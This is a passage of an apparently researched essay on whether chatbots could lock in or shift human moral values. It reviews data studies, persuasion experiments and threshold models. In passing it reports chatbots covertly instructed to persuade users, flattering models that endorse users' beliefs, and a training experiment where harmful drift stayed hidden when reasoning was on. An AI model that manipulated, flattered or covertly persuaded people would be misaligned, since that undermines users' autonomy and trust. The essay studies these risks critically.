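| Switch to GPT-3.5-0613 | Bent downwards | Broadly agree |
| Switch to GPT-3.5-0125 | Bent downwards | Four of five show no significant fall |

The two models may show opposite trends partly because people moved some kinds of work from one to the other. To rule out changes in who was using the site, the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each further update affected the diversity of a given person's conversations. All six estimates, one for each way of measuring or filtering, were negative, but only two were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and 0.030). The main measure had a p-value of 0.07. None of the estimates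 would pass a strict correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008, though that correction is harsh when the measures overlap.

A larger problem is that all these measures track which topics people discuss, not which side they take. If one user argues for abortion and another argues against it, both mention the same concept, so their disagreement adds no measured diversity. Measured diversity could therefore be high in a population that agrees on every moral question, or low in one that is bitterly divided over a single question.

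A single popular subject can also sharply lower lineage diversity. In the tree of a million concepts, if one concept made up 3% of mentions and every other pair were unrelated, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.5. A news story could cause such a drop for a few weeks. The alternative measures are less affected by this, so their disagreement over the last GPT-3.5 update is more troubling.

A new version can also change a chatbot's tone, its refusals or the length of its answers, and any of these might affect what people ask next. The kink design can therefore link a fall in diversity to an update, but this doesn't show that the new model had learned its users' beliefs and was repeating them. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred, and call their evidence preliminary. In an earlier workshop abstract, they say that a loss of diversity in ChatGPT data prompted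 the research. If they saw that loss in WildChat, they tested their hypothesis on the same conversations that led them to it, so the test was not independent.

Later studies of chatbot records give more reason for caution. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with data from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat contains far more programming and creative writing, and its users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot users as a group changed considerably over six months, but individuals changed little. The shift came mainly from newcomers, whose habits differed from those of earlier users. Turnover among users can therefore change the average conversation, just as generational replacement can change poll results even when hardly anyone changes their mind.

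Hicke and Tomlinson also found that individual Copilot users narrowed the range of tasks and subjects they used the chatbot for by roughly 10–30%, while WildChat users with low or moderate activity widened theirs. The WildChat result is less certain because the dataset identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share.

Lock-in requires a population to become less varied, but people can settle into habits without becoming more alike. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that most WildChat users settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within three to five conversations. These patterns differed between users, and the differences did not shrink with experience. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. However, phrasing is very different from moral belief, and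 choosing a new model is different from receiving an update.

Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments as the next step. AI companies could run them on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some participants. A narrower range of topics could have many causes, so a test for lock-in would need to record people's opinions directly and then present those people with a good counterargument.

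### From facts to values

The theorem applies only to questions with a true answer that the group could get wrong. One such question is what share of a country's households have married parents. It is much less clear that any fact settles whether an unmarried couple without children is a family.

If there are moral truths, people's experiences and intuitions might serve as observations of them. The model also assumes that errors are independent and cancel out on average, but moral errors often aren't independent and don't cancel out. In a society that accepts slavery, most people's intuitions err in the same direction, so a plain average of them would be wrong even without a chatbot. The feedback loop could make that error harder to correct by giving almost no weight to people who later come to see things differently.

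If there are no moral truths, the beliefs in the theorem can't be called false, but the arithmetic of the weights still holds. Above the threshold, the earliest views keep most of the influence and later experience has almost none. Suppose a chatbot's first users mostly hold the older definition of a family, and many people later change their minds after living next door to unmarried parents. Their new views would barely change what the chatbot tells the next user. We can call this a kind of value lock-in without claiming that either definition is correct.

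It is less certain that people revise moral views by the model's rule. On a factual question, it makes sense to give more weight to a view with more evidence behind it. But moral views also tie people to a religion, a party or a family, and some people hold a view more firmly when they learn that most others reject it. The model could represent these people only with a negative trust weight, which the theorem does not allow. Arguments also work differently from observations. One good objection may lead someone to drop a view they have heard a thousand times, whereas in the model a single observation can never outweigh a large body of earlier ones.

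The model also assumes that the right answer never changes. Even a person with r below 1 gives equal weight to old and new observations, so after 1,000 weeks of evidence about past conditions, she would need another 1,000 weeks to move halfway to a new answer. Moral questions often change with laws, technology and ways of living, so a slow response to such changes would not by itself show that a chatbot had pushed people over the threshold.

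Acemoglu and colleagues' benchmark is easier to apply to values, because researchers can calculate the average of people's starting views without knowing whether any of those views is right. They could then measure how far an AI system had pulled the eventual consensus away from that average. But the benchmark measures only closeness to existing opinion, so a slaveholding society that kept its original average would get a perfect score.

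## How the loop could speed up unreflective change

The feedback loop can also cause moral drift, moving a population away from its starting values. There are several arguments that this is likely, and the one that goes furthest back in history does not depend on AI.

### Competition between cultures

Robin Hanson argues that norms shared by a whole culture improve only through selection among many cultures, as those with worse norms shrink, collapse or copy neighbouring cultures. A household can try a new way of cooking and drop it if the food is bad, but it can't easily try a different rule about when people should marry or what the young owe the old, because neighbours punish people who break such rules and the effects may take generations to appear.

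*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* is another writer's summary of a talk Hanson gave in 2024. Hanson argues that selection between species does more for adaptation than selection within a species, and he thinks the same is true of cultures. Over the last couple of centuries, the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and the famines and wars that once eliminated cultures have become rarer. Norms still change, but nearly all the change now happens within cultures, where there is little selection for norms that help a culture last.

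A toy calculation shows how weaker selection and faster change compound. Suppose that in each generation selection removes 20% of the distance between a norm and the point that serves the culture best, and the norm then moves at random by about 1 unit. In the long run, the norm will typically be about 1.7 units from the best point. Doubling the size of the random moves raises this distance to 3.3 units, and cutting selection to 2% raises it to 5. Both changes together raise it to 10, and with no selection the distance grows without limit.

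The calculation assumes that norms change at random, which critics of Hanson's view deny. If people change their norms because they have reasoned better, as MacAskill believes they often do, the changes have a direction, and competition between cultures isn't needed to correct them. Polling work by Strimling and colleagues gives this view some support, since the balance of harm and fairness arguments predicted which side of a moral issue would gain. Hanson can answer that an argument may persuade people without helping their culture survive. A couple may have excellent reasons for having only one child, and stand by them on reflection, while their culture loses members. This counts as drift only in Hanson's sense, so the two sides disagree partly about what norms are for.

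Hanson's hopes for AI rest on the same theory. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he observes that most people oppose giving markets more control over human life but seem more willing to let markets control AI. Competition for profit could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to stop their drift. He thinks people could prevent this either by loving AIs too much and giving them rights that shield them from the market, or by fearing them too much and passing laws that tie AI to human culture. On this view, much of what others call alignment would stop AI cultures from adapting. A commenter replied that the obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to cut humans out.

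AI might also break up the groups that selection acts on. A reader's comment on *the end of culture*, another post on Hanson's blog, suggests that AI could give everyone endlessly personalised media. Individuals would then differ more, but few groups would share a norm long enough for competition between groups to test it.

Surveys and population records could test Hanson's account. If he is right, norms in different countries should be converging while changing faster within each country, and the cultures that change most should later do worse at keeping or attracting members. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found little change in most survey answers across eight countries over four decades. This weakens his claim about speed, though four decades is short compared with the centuries he has in mind. To show that AI adds to the process, researchers would also have to find faster convergence where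 people rely on the same few chatbots.

### Ideas that spread without serving people

Hanson's remedy, market selection among AI cultures, is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human needs because it depended on people. Someone had to invent a moral rule, remember it and think it worth passing on. Many harmful ideas spread anyway, but an idea that ruined everyone who adopted it would have had few people left to spread it.

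AI can take over these steps one at a time. A model writes a text, a recommendation system chooses who sees it, and other models summarise it and learn from it. As people do less of this work, the spread of an idea depends less on whether the idea benefits them.

Suppose a city uses software to draft housing forms, and landlords use software to process them. Both programs can handle a household with one marriage certificate but return errors for three cousins raising a child together. The drafting software learns to avoid errors, so it drops the boxes the cousins would have ticked. Schools and insurers then copy the forms. A narrow definition of family has now spread through the city, even though no official prefers it and it leaves some residents worse off.

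One objection is that a company will lose money if its AI system annoys its customers. This objection is strongest where those customers are also the people whose lives the system affects, but here the customer is the landlord, not the cousins.

The Sydney episode is weaker support for this argument than it first appears, because Sydney spread by fascinating people, so human interest still determined what spread. Finding an idea whose spread human interest cannot explain would clearly confirm the argument. Researchers could look for one by setting up chains of human and AI participants who each choose which of several moral rules to pass on, while a separate group of people rates how well each rule would serve them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these ratings should predict which rules survive in all-human chains, but become less predictive as AI models make more of the choices. Shiiku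 and colleagues ran a similar experiment with stories, but they measured how much variety survived, not whether the surviving stories were useful to anyone.

### Answers that keep customers

Commercial pressure could change a chatbot's moral advice without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot that differ only in what they tell adults who have quarrelled with their parents. The first says they owe their parents nothing, and the second gives considerations on both sides. The next day, 52% of users who got the first version return, compared with 50% for the second. With 100,000 users in each group, chance would almost never produce that gap, so the developer has sound statistical grounds for releasing the first version. Millions of people then hear its answer, although nobody at the company has considered what children owe their parents.

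In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering and agreeable, and explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. Relying on such feedback can change what a model tells a very large number of people before its developer notices the problem.

Flattery does not obviously speed up moral change, though. A chatbot that agrees with everyone reinforces the views of conservatives and radicals alike, which leaves average opinion where it was. Companies that sell to schools and governments have a further reason to avoid giving offence, which favours views that are already common. Commercial pressure would cause fast drift only where the answer that keeps customers differs from what most of them believe and most of them get the same answer.

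The best evidence would come from the companies' own tests. It would have to show that a developer chose a version for its effect on how much people used the product, that this version gave different moral advice, and that its users' opinions then moved further toward that advice than those of users who kept the old version. Experiments can measure the last step separately. To find out whether the change was drift, researchers could tell some users how the company had chosen the answer, go through the arguments on each side with them, and ask for their opinions again.

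### Values that differ between releases

A new model can have different values from the previous one even if its developer is not trying to attract customers. A change in the training text, the raters or the training method can alter its moral answers, and a company can switch its users to the new model almost at once. Providers also update models without changing their names (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*), so users may not know that the model advising them has changed.

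Moral tests find differences between models of different generations and sizes. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave a range of models 116 short moral stories and compared their judgements with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. The stories draw on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns. Most models favoured care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more than the Americans did. Each provider's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller ones.

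If people adopt the views of such models, opinion will move towards care and fairness, as Strimling and colleagues' theory predicts it would even without their influence. A shift caused by chatbots might then look like the existing trend speeding up.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested models on dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule. In the plain versions, 19 of 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. Newer releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to lean that way more strongly than older ones. Scherrer and colleagues had found much weaker leanings in models in 2023. But most models shifted towards breaking the rule when the researchers added details about consequences, emotions or relationships. Real requests for advice are full of such details, so a model's answer to a plain dilemma is a poor predictor of the advice it gives users.

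Political answers have changed too. *"Turning right"?* (2025) found that newer versions of ChatGPT stayed on the libertarian left of a political test but had moved significantly to the right. No single plan obviously explains more care, more rule-keeping and a move to the right. This pattern could arise because developers were not steering the changes, or because the tests measured different things or were noisy.

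*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive releases of the GPT (GPT-2 to GPT-5), Qwen and Llama families and found that the values the models expressed became more tightly clustered in all three. Training a model to follow instructions narrowed the cluster and also moved its centre, in a direction that varied from model to model. A moving centre could speed up moral change by pulling users' opinions along with it, while a narrower cluster could contribute to lock-in because it leaves users with fewer alternatives.

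Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026) addresses the question most directly, by following moral values across released editions of 14 models. According to Kaplan, however, neither this study nor the others on change in released models state how small a change their tests could detect. The same model can answer the same question differently when asked again. In a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version gave conflicting answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in the other. A difference of a few points between two releases may therefore be random variation.

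Kaplan proposes a null test, which compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model to see how much apparent change is noise. *The Moving Target* applied a similar standard to three generations of each of four open model families. Across 36,000 decisions, the change from one generation to the next was well above what the researchers would expect from noise. But the questions came from trustworthiness benchmarks, so the result does not show that moral values changed.

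A test can also miss a real change. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, one that writes out its thinking before answering, on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. The model's answers looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with its reasoning turned off, they got steadily worse as that share rose. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, and ordinary releases may behave differently, but a comparison of moral values that uses only one reasoning setting could wrongly suggest that nothing has changed.

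To show unplanned change in models convincingly, researchers could ask successive releases the same moral questions in both settings. The differences would have to be larger than the null test allows and in directions the developer had not announced. To show unplanned change in people, researchers could stagger a release, giving some users the new model weeks before others. The early group's opinions should shift first, and the later group's should shift after they switch.

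### A distorted society with little drift

Following real people is slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate them. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 AI personas based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. Each persona had a biography, a style of arguing and a position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (personal freedom and tolerance). Each persona had about six conversations, on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After every conversation, the program added a summary to the persona's memory, including any change of mind. Another model then judged which values the persona had expressed.

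| | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas that showed their assigned values at the start (strict measure) | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Personas that drifted later (strict measure) | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented: assigned → final | 10.3% → 18.4% | 10.3% → 37.2% | 10.3% → 39.2% |
| Balanced on both scales: assigned → final | 19.8% → 13.0% | 19.8% → 7.7% | 19.8% → 6.6% |

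Atif and colleagues found that very few personas drifted, yet the society ended up with very different values from the ones the researchers had assigned. Both results can hold because the researchers measured drift against each persona's first two conversations, but measured the population's distortion against the assigned profiles. More than half of the personas already differed from their profiles in those first two conversations, and most then stayed where they were.

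Even if every persona that drifted ended up with a traditional and survival-oriented profile, drift would account for less than a quarter of the increase in such profiles with either model. Among 1,000 GPT-4o personas, 103 would start with these profiles and 184 would finish with them, an increase of 81, but only about 19 personas would drift. With Gemma, the increase would be 289, and 64 personas would drift.

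The biographies seem to have caused some of the mismatch between the personas and their assigned values. When the researchers removed them in a smaller test with 82 personas, the share of GPT-4o personas that showed their assigned values rose from 44% to 71%. Personas instructed to argue persuasively were especially likely to depart from their profiles. Atif and colleagues suspect that such instructions trigger a general style of argument the model learned in training, which competes with the assigned values.

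The measurement may have caused some of the distortion. All 15 subjects concerned work, education or making a living, and a person of any outlook who discusses unemployment benefits will talk about security. The judging model's assessments agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The drift figures may also be too low, because a persona's final position was measured over its whole history, including the first two conversations, so a change of mind in the last conversation would barely affect it.

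Even with perfect measurement, the study would provide little evidence about how people's values change. The low drift matches the stability that Kiley and Vaisey found in American adults, but a persona is stable because the same model, with the same training, produces every reply. Models' replies can also fail to reflect what matters morally in a situation. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios. People rated someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves at 2.56, but someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children at −0.32. GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same, at 3.70 and 3.81.

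The agent society suggests another way AI could cause rapid moral change. If people let AI assistants write their posts, reviews and letters to officials, the values expressed in public could shift immediately, before anyone has changed their mind. Later models would learn from that writing, and readers might mistake it for their neighbours' own views. Researchers could test for this by asking people privately for their views, comparing the answers with what their assistants write in their names, and checking a year later whether the private views have moved towards what the assistants wrote.

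## How far conversations with AI move people's views

Both worries assume that chatbots change what real people believe. In recent experiments, chatbots that argued for one position throughout a conversation changed people's opinions a lot, but brief arguments inserted into everyday chats changed them very little. Only one follow-up lasted longer than a few weeks, and it found that most of the effect had worn off. Most of this evidence concerns government policy, and the main experiment on moral judgements is small.

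### An experiment on moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated each one from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. For four of the wrongs, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as a preference for cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight cases once more.

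The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The table gives the average ratings of the 26 participants whom the chatbot pushed toward leniency on some cases and strictness on others.

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
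| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot discussed something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The effect seems to last and even grow. But the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and the ratings might have moved that way without it because of regression to the mean. People's answers vary from day to day, so the answer after an unusually high or low one will probably be closer to that person's average.

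The control ratings in the bottom row are a poor test of this explanation. They averaged 5.4 because they mixed high and low ratings, so movements towards the middle would cancel out. The study's overall persuasion score has the same weakness. For the cases the chatbot discussed, the score counts any movement in the intended direction, which was nearly always towards the middle, but for the control cases it counts only the net rise or fall.

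In a supplementary check, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute chat, and the ratings that the chatbot argued about moved significantly more than the controls (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). Over the next two weeks, though, the control ratings that began above 5 also fell, even though the chatbot had never discussed those cases. The researchers stress that the ratings already pushed towards leniency held steady over those two weeks. But by then both sets of ratings were below their starting points, and the check does not test whether the chatbot's arguments had produced a larger fall overall. The evidence is therefore reasonable for an immediate change but weak for a lasting one.

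Even the immediate change may come partly from thinking about the case for five minutes, since participants had only 13 seconds to give their first rating. A balanced discussion of the same case would have been a better control than a chat about pets. In an experiment with 83 people, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, as did 31% of those who talked to a balanced one.

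It is also unclear whether the changes in Hong Kong count as moral drift. The chatbot was instructed to make each rating "more justified and more reflective", for example by asking whether the harm could be undone, so participants might have endorsed the result. But it picked considerations that favored a direction determined only by the first rating, and it didn't tell participants what that direction was.

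### Long arguments and passing remarks

Much larger experiments leave little doubt that chatbots can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

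The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the models. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

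The models seem to have won by writing more, with replies averaging 294 words compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false. Some of this persuasion would count as drift if it concerned morals, since people would not accept a false claim on reflection.

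Outside experiments, few people spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they gave 1,422 of the voters a version with a hidden instruction to argue briefly against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

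Eight weeks of this moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a more sensitive measure based on three questions, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect. Another 632 participants used the ordinary chatbot for the whole period and then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view. That conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, or 0.36 standard deviations on the three-question measure.

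One reason for the gap is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered it. Openings were rare even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money, and had added economic news and conversation starters partway through to create more of them.

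When the chatbot did make hidden arguments, they were also short and had little effect. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. Velez and colleagues estimate that the views of people who received at least one hidden argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities had over twice as many of these conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

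Even though this effort was restrained, participants who received the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

Hidden influence can be much stronger when it enters a person's own writing. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University asked 2,582 people to write short essays on disputed questions, some of them with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that in the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, the views of people who used the tool were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. Views also shifted among the roughly 30% of tool users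 who accepted none of the suggested text.

A second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see that people who received suggestions had moved from their starting points while the control group had not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

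The first experiment is better evidence of drift than the others because it compared two ways of presenting the tool's arguments. Participants who read them as a list before writing changed their views less than those who received them as suggestions. The arguments favoured the same side in both cases, so something about the way they were delivered added to their effect.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by replaying writing sessions to 19 participants and analysing the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought. Writers then spent their effort judging the suggested idea and building on it instead of producing their own. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

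### Why the results differ

The persuasion in the autocomplete tool was also hidden, yet it moved people about as far as the open conversation about basic income, which shifted answers by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Secrecy therefore does not explain why the hidden arguments about basic income had so little effect. Both the tool and the open conversation required participants to think about a single topic for several minutes.

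A preliminary test by Velez and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave the chatbot a similar hidden instruction to speak well of social media, but this time they paid participants to discuss it. Participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as they had after eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income.

AI can be less persuasive when people are suspicious of it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found, in two studies with 3,208 participants, that a short warning about AI persuasion reduced a chatbot's influence. But warnings made no difference in the autocomplete experiment, whether people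 saw them before or after writing. People may find it easier to discount what a chatbot tells them than an idea they have already worked into their own essay.

The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect, and neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The shift in opinion about social media had shrunk from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations three weeks later. Velez and colleagues planned a later survey on basic income but dropped it because the first effect was so small. The autocomplete experiments measured only short-term change.

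### From individuals to a whole society

A rough calculation shows what these effects could add up to if every chatbot argued for the same side. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation moved answers by the equivalent of 12 points on a 100-point scale, which raised support by 21 percentage points. At the same ratio, the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found months later would correspond to about 3 percentage points of support. If half of all adults had one such conversation a year, support would rise by about 1.6 points a year, close to the pace at which Americans came to support same-sex marriage. If only one adult in 20 did, it would rise by less than 0.2 points. The calculation assumes that the remaining effects fade no further, that they add up from year to year, and that nobody argues for the other side.

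Hidden remarks could also match that pace if their effect grew by 1 point every eight weeks, or more than 6 points a year. But weekly surveys during the basic-income experiment showed no sign that the effect was building up.

Conversations with AI about politics are fairly uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Chatbots may have more chances to influence people's moral views than this figure suggests. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a brother or move a parent into a care home has chosen the subject, wants an answer, and may discuss it at length. Such exchanges are more like the open conversations than the passing remarks. An experiment on everyday moral advice would be more informative than another on policy.

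If chatbots push different people in different directions, average opinion may hardly move. In the basic-income experiment, the chatbot argued against each user's view. Opponents of the policy moved towards it by 0.057 standard deviations, and supporters moved away by 0.022. Given the sizes of the two groups, these shifts would have raised average support by less than 0.01 standard deviations.

A chatbot that argues with everyone could make opinions more alike by drawing both sides towards the middle. In a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 weakened political attitudes but did not strengthen them (*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*). However, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that moderates are easier to persuade and that people with more extreme views may hold to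 their views when a chatbot disagrees with them.

Commercial chatbots are more likely to agree with their users than to argue with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, cites a study in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' beliefs almost 50% more often than other people did and left users more convinced that they were right. Such agreement would make individuals less likely to change their views, which is closer to value lock-in than to moral drift.

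Chatbots can also influence opinion when nobody intends it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots' answers to simple questions about historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, adds that this can happen even when the answers are accurate.

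Unplanned influences from rival companies' models may not cancel out. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had people in Britain write paragraphs on political questions, both alone and with ordinary help from Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were written with AI rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. They also saw the AI-assisted writers as more alike on most of the qualities they rated. No two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any of these qualities.

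The writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Other readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs more persuasive by 1.4 points out of 100. Such help exaggerates the writer's view, whichever side they are on, so it would not by itself move average opinion. A political lean shared by most models could move it, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could catch a company's secret instruction by watching for changes in a chatbot's answers. That method would miss a lean that every model has had from the start, because the answers would not change.

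None of these experiments on policy and morals trained a new model on the opinions that the first model had changed, which would have completed the feedback loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer, but with a much simpler task. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the system disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed, and their later judgements became more biased. People may change their minds more easily about faces than about moral questions.

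## Tipping points, hidden opinions and cascades

Persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation changes the views of the person who has it. But people also watch one another before they speak or act, so a chatbot that changes a few minds could indirectly change many others, or none. Threshold models describe how many others must speak or act before each person will. In theories of preference falsification, people wait because they fear disapproval, while in theories of information cascades, they wait because they trust other people's judgement.

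### One person in a crowd of 100

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. (In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, the threshold is a level of trust, not a number of people.) One person has a threshold of 0, another a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

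If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. He warns against inferring what individuals want from what a group does.

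The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is 12, solving the equation gives about 4 rioters out of 100. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. A slightly more varied crowd has a few more people willing to go early, and they are enough to bring in the rest.

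The same rule could govern whether people in a small town openly call an unmarried couple and their children a family. Two towns with almost the same opinions could end up with opposite norms, and a survey of average opinion would not explain why.

Real crowds are probably less sensitive to a single person than this example suggests. In the model from Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), people sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act after it is. In one version, a person with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining when only one person in 100 has done so. Someone is therefore likely to join at the point where Granovetter's riot stopped. This randomness makes the outcome depend more on how much the group wants to act and less on its exact membership, especially in large groups.

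### Saying what one does not believe

The economist Timur Kuran uses preference falsification to explain why people might wait even when they already favour a change. Preference falsification means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), each person weighs the rewards of siding with the stronger camp against the discomfort of hiding their real opinion.

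In a simple version of the model, x is how far a person privately favours a reform, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is the share of people they expect to support it publicly. If reputation and integrity count equally, the person supports the reform in public when

x + S > 1

Suppose everyone in a town has an x of 0.7. If they all expect nobody to speak up against the old norm, they all defend it, although they would reject it in a secret ballot. If something makes them expect more than 30% of people to speak up, they all switch at once, without any change in their private opinions. An unpopular norm can therefore last a long time and then collapse after a small push.

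Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Hidden opposition would explain these mistakes, but so would a rapid change in what Iranians privately thought. Only records of private opinion from before the revolution could distinguish the two explanations, and few people living under a dictatorship will answer an interviewer honestly.

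### Trusting other people's judgement

In an information cascade, people follow others because they think the others know something. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can lead sensible people to ignore what they know themselves. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) is a later review that explains the model.

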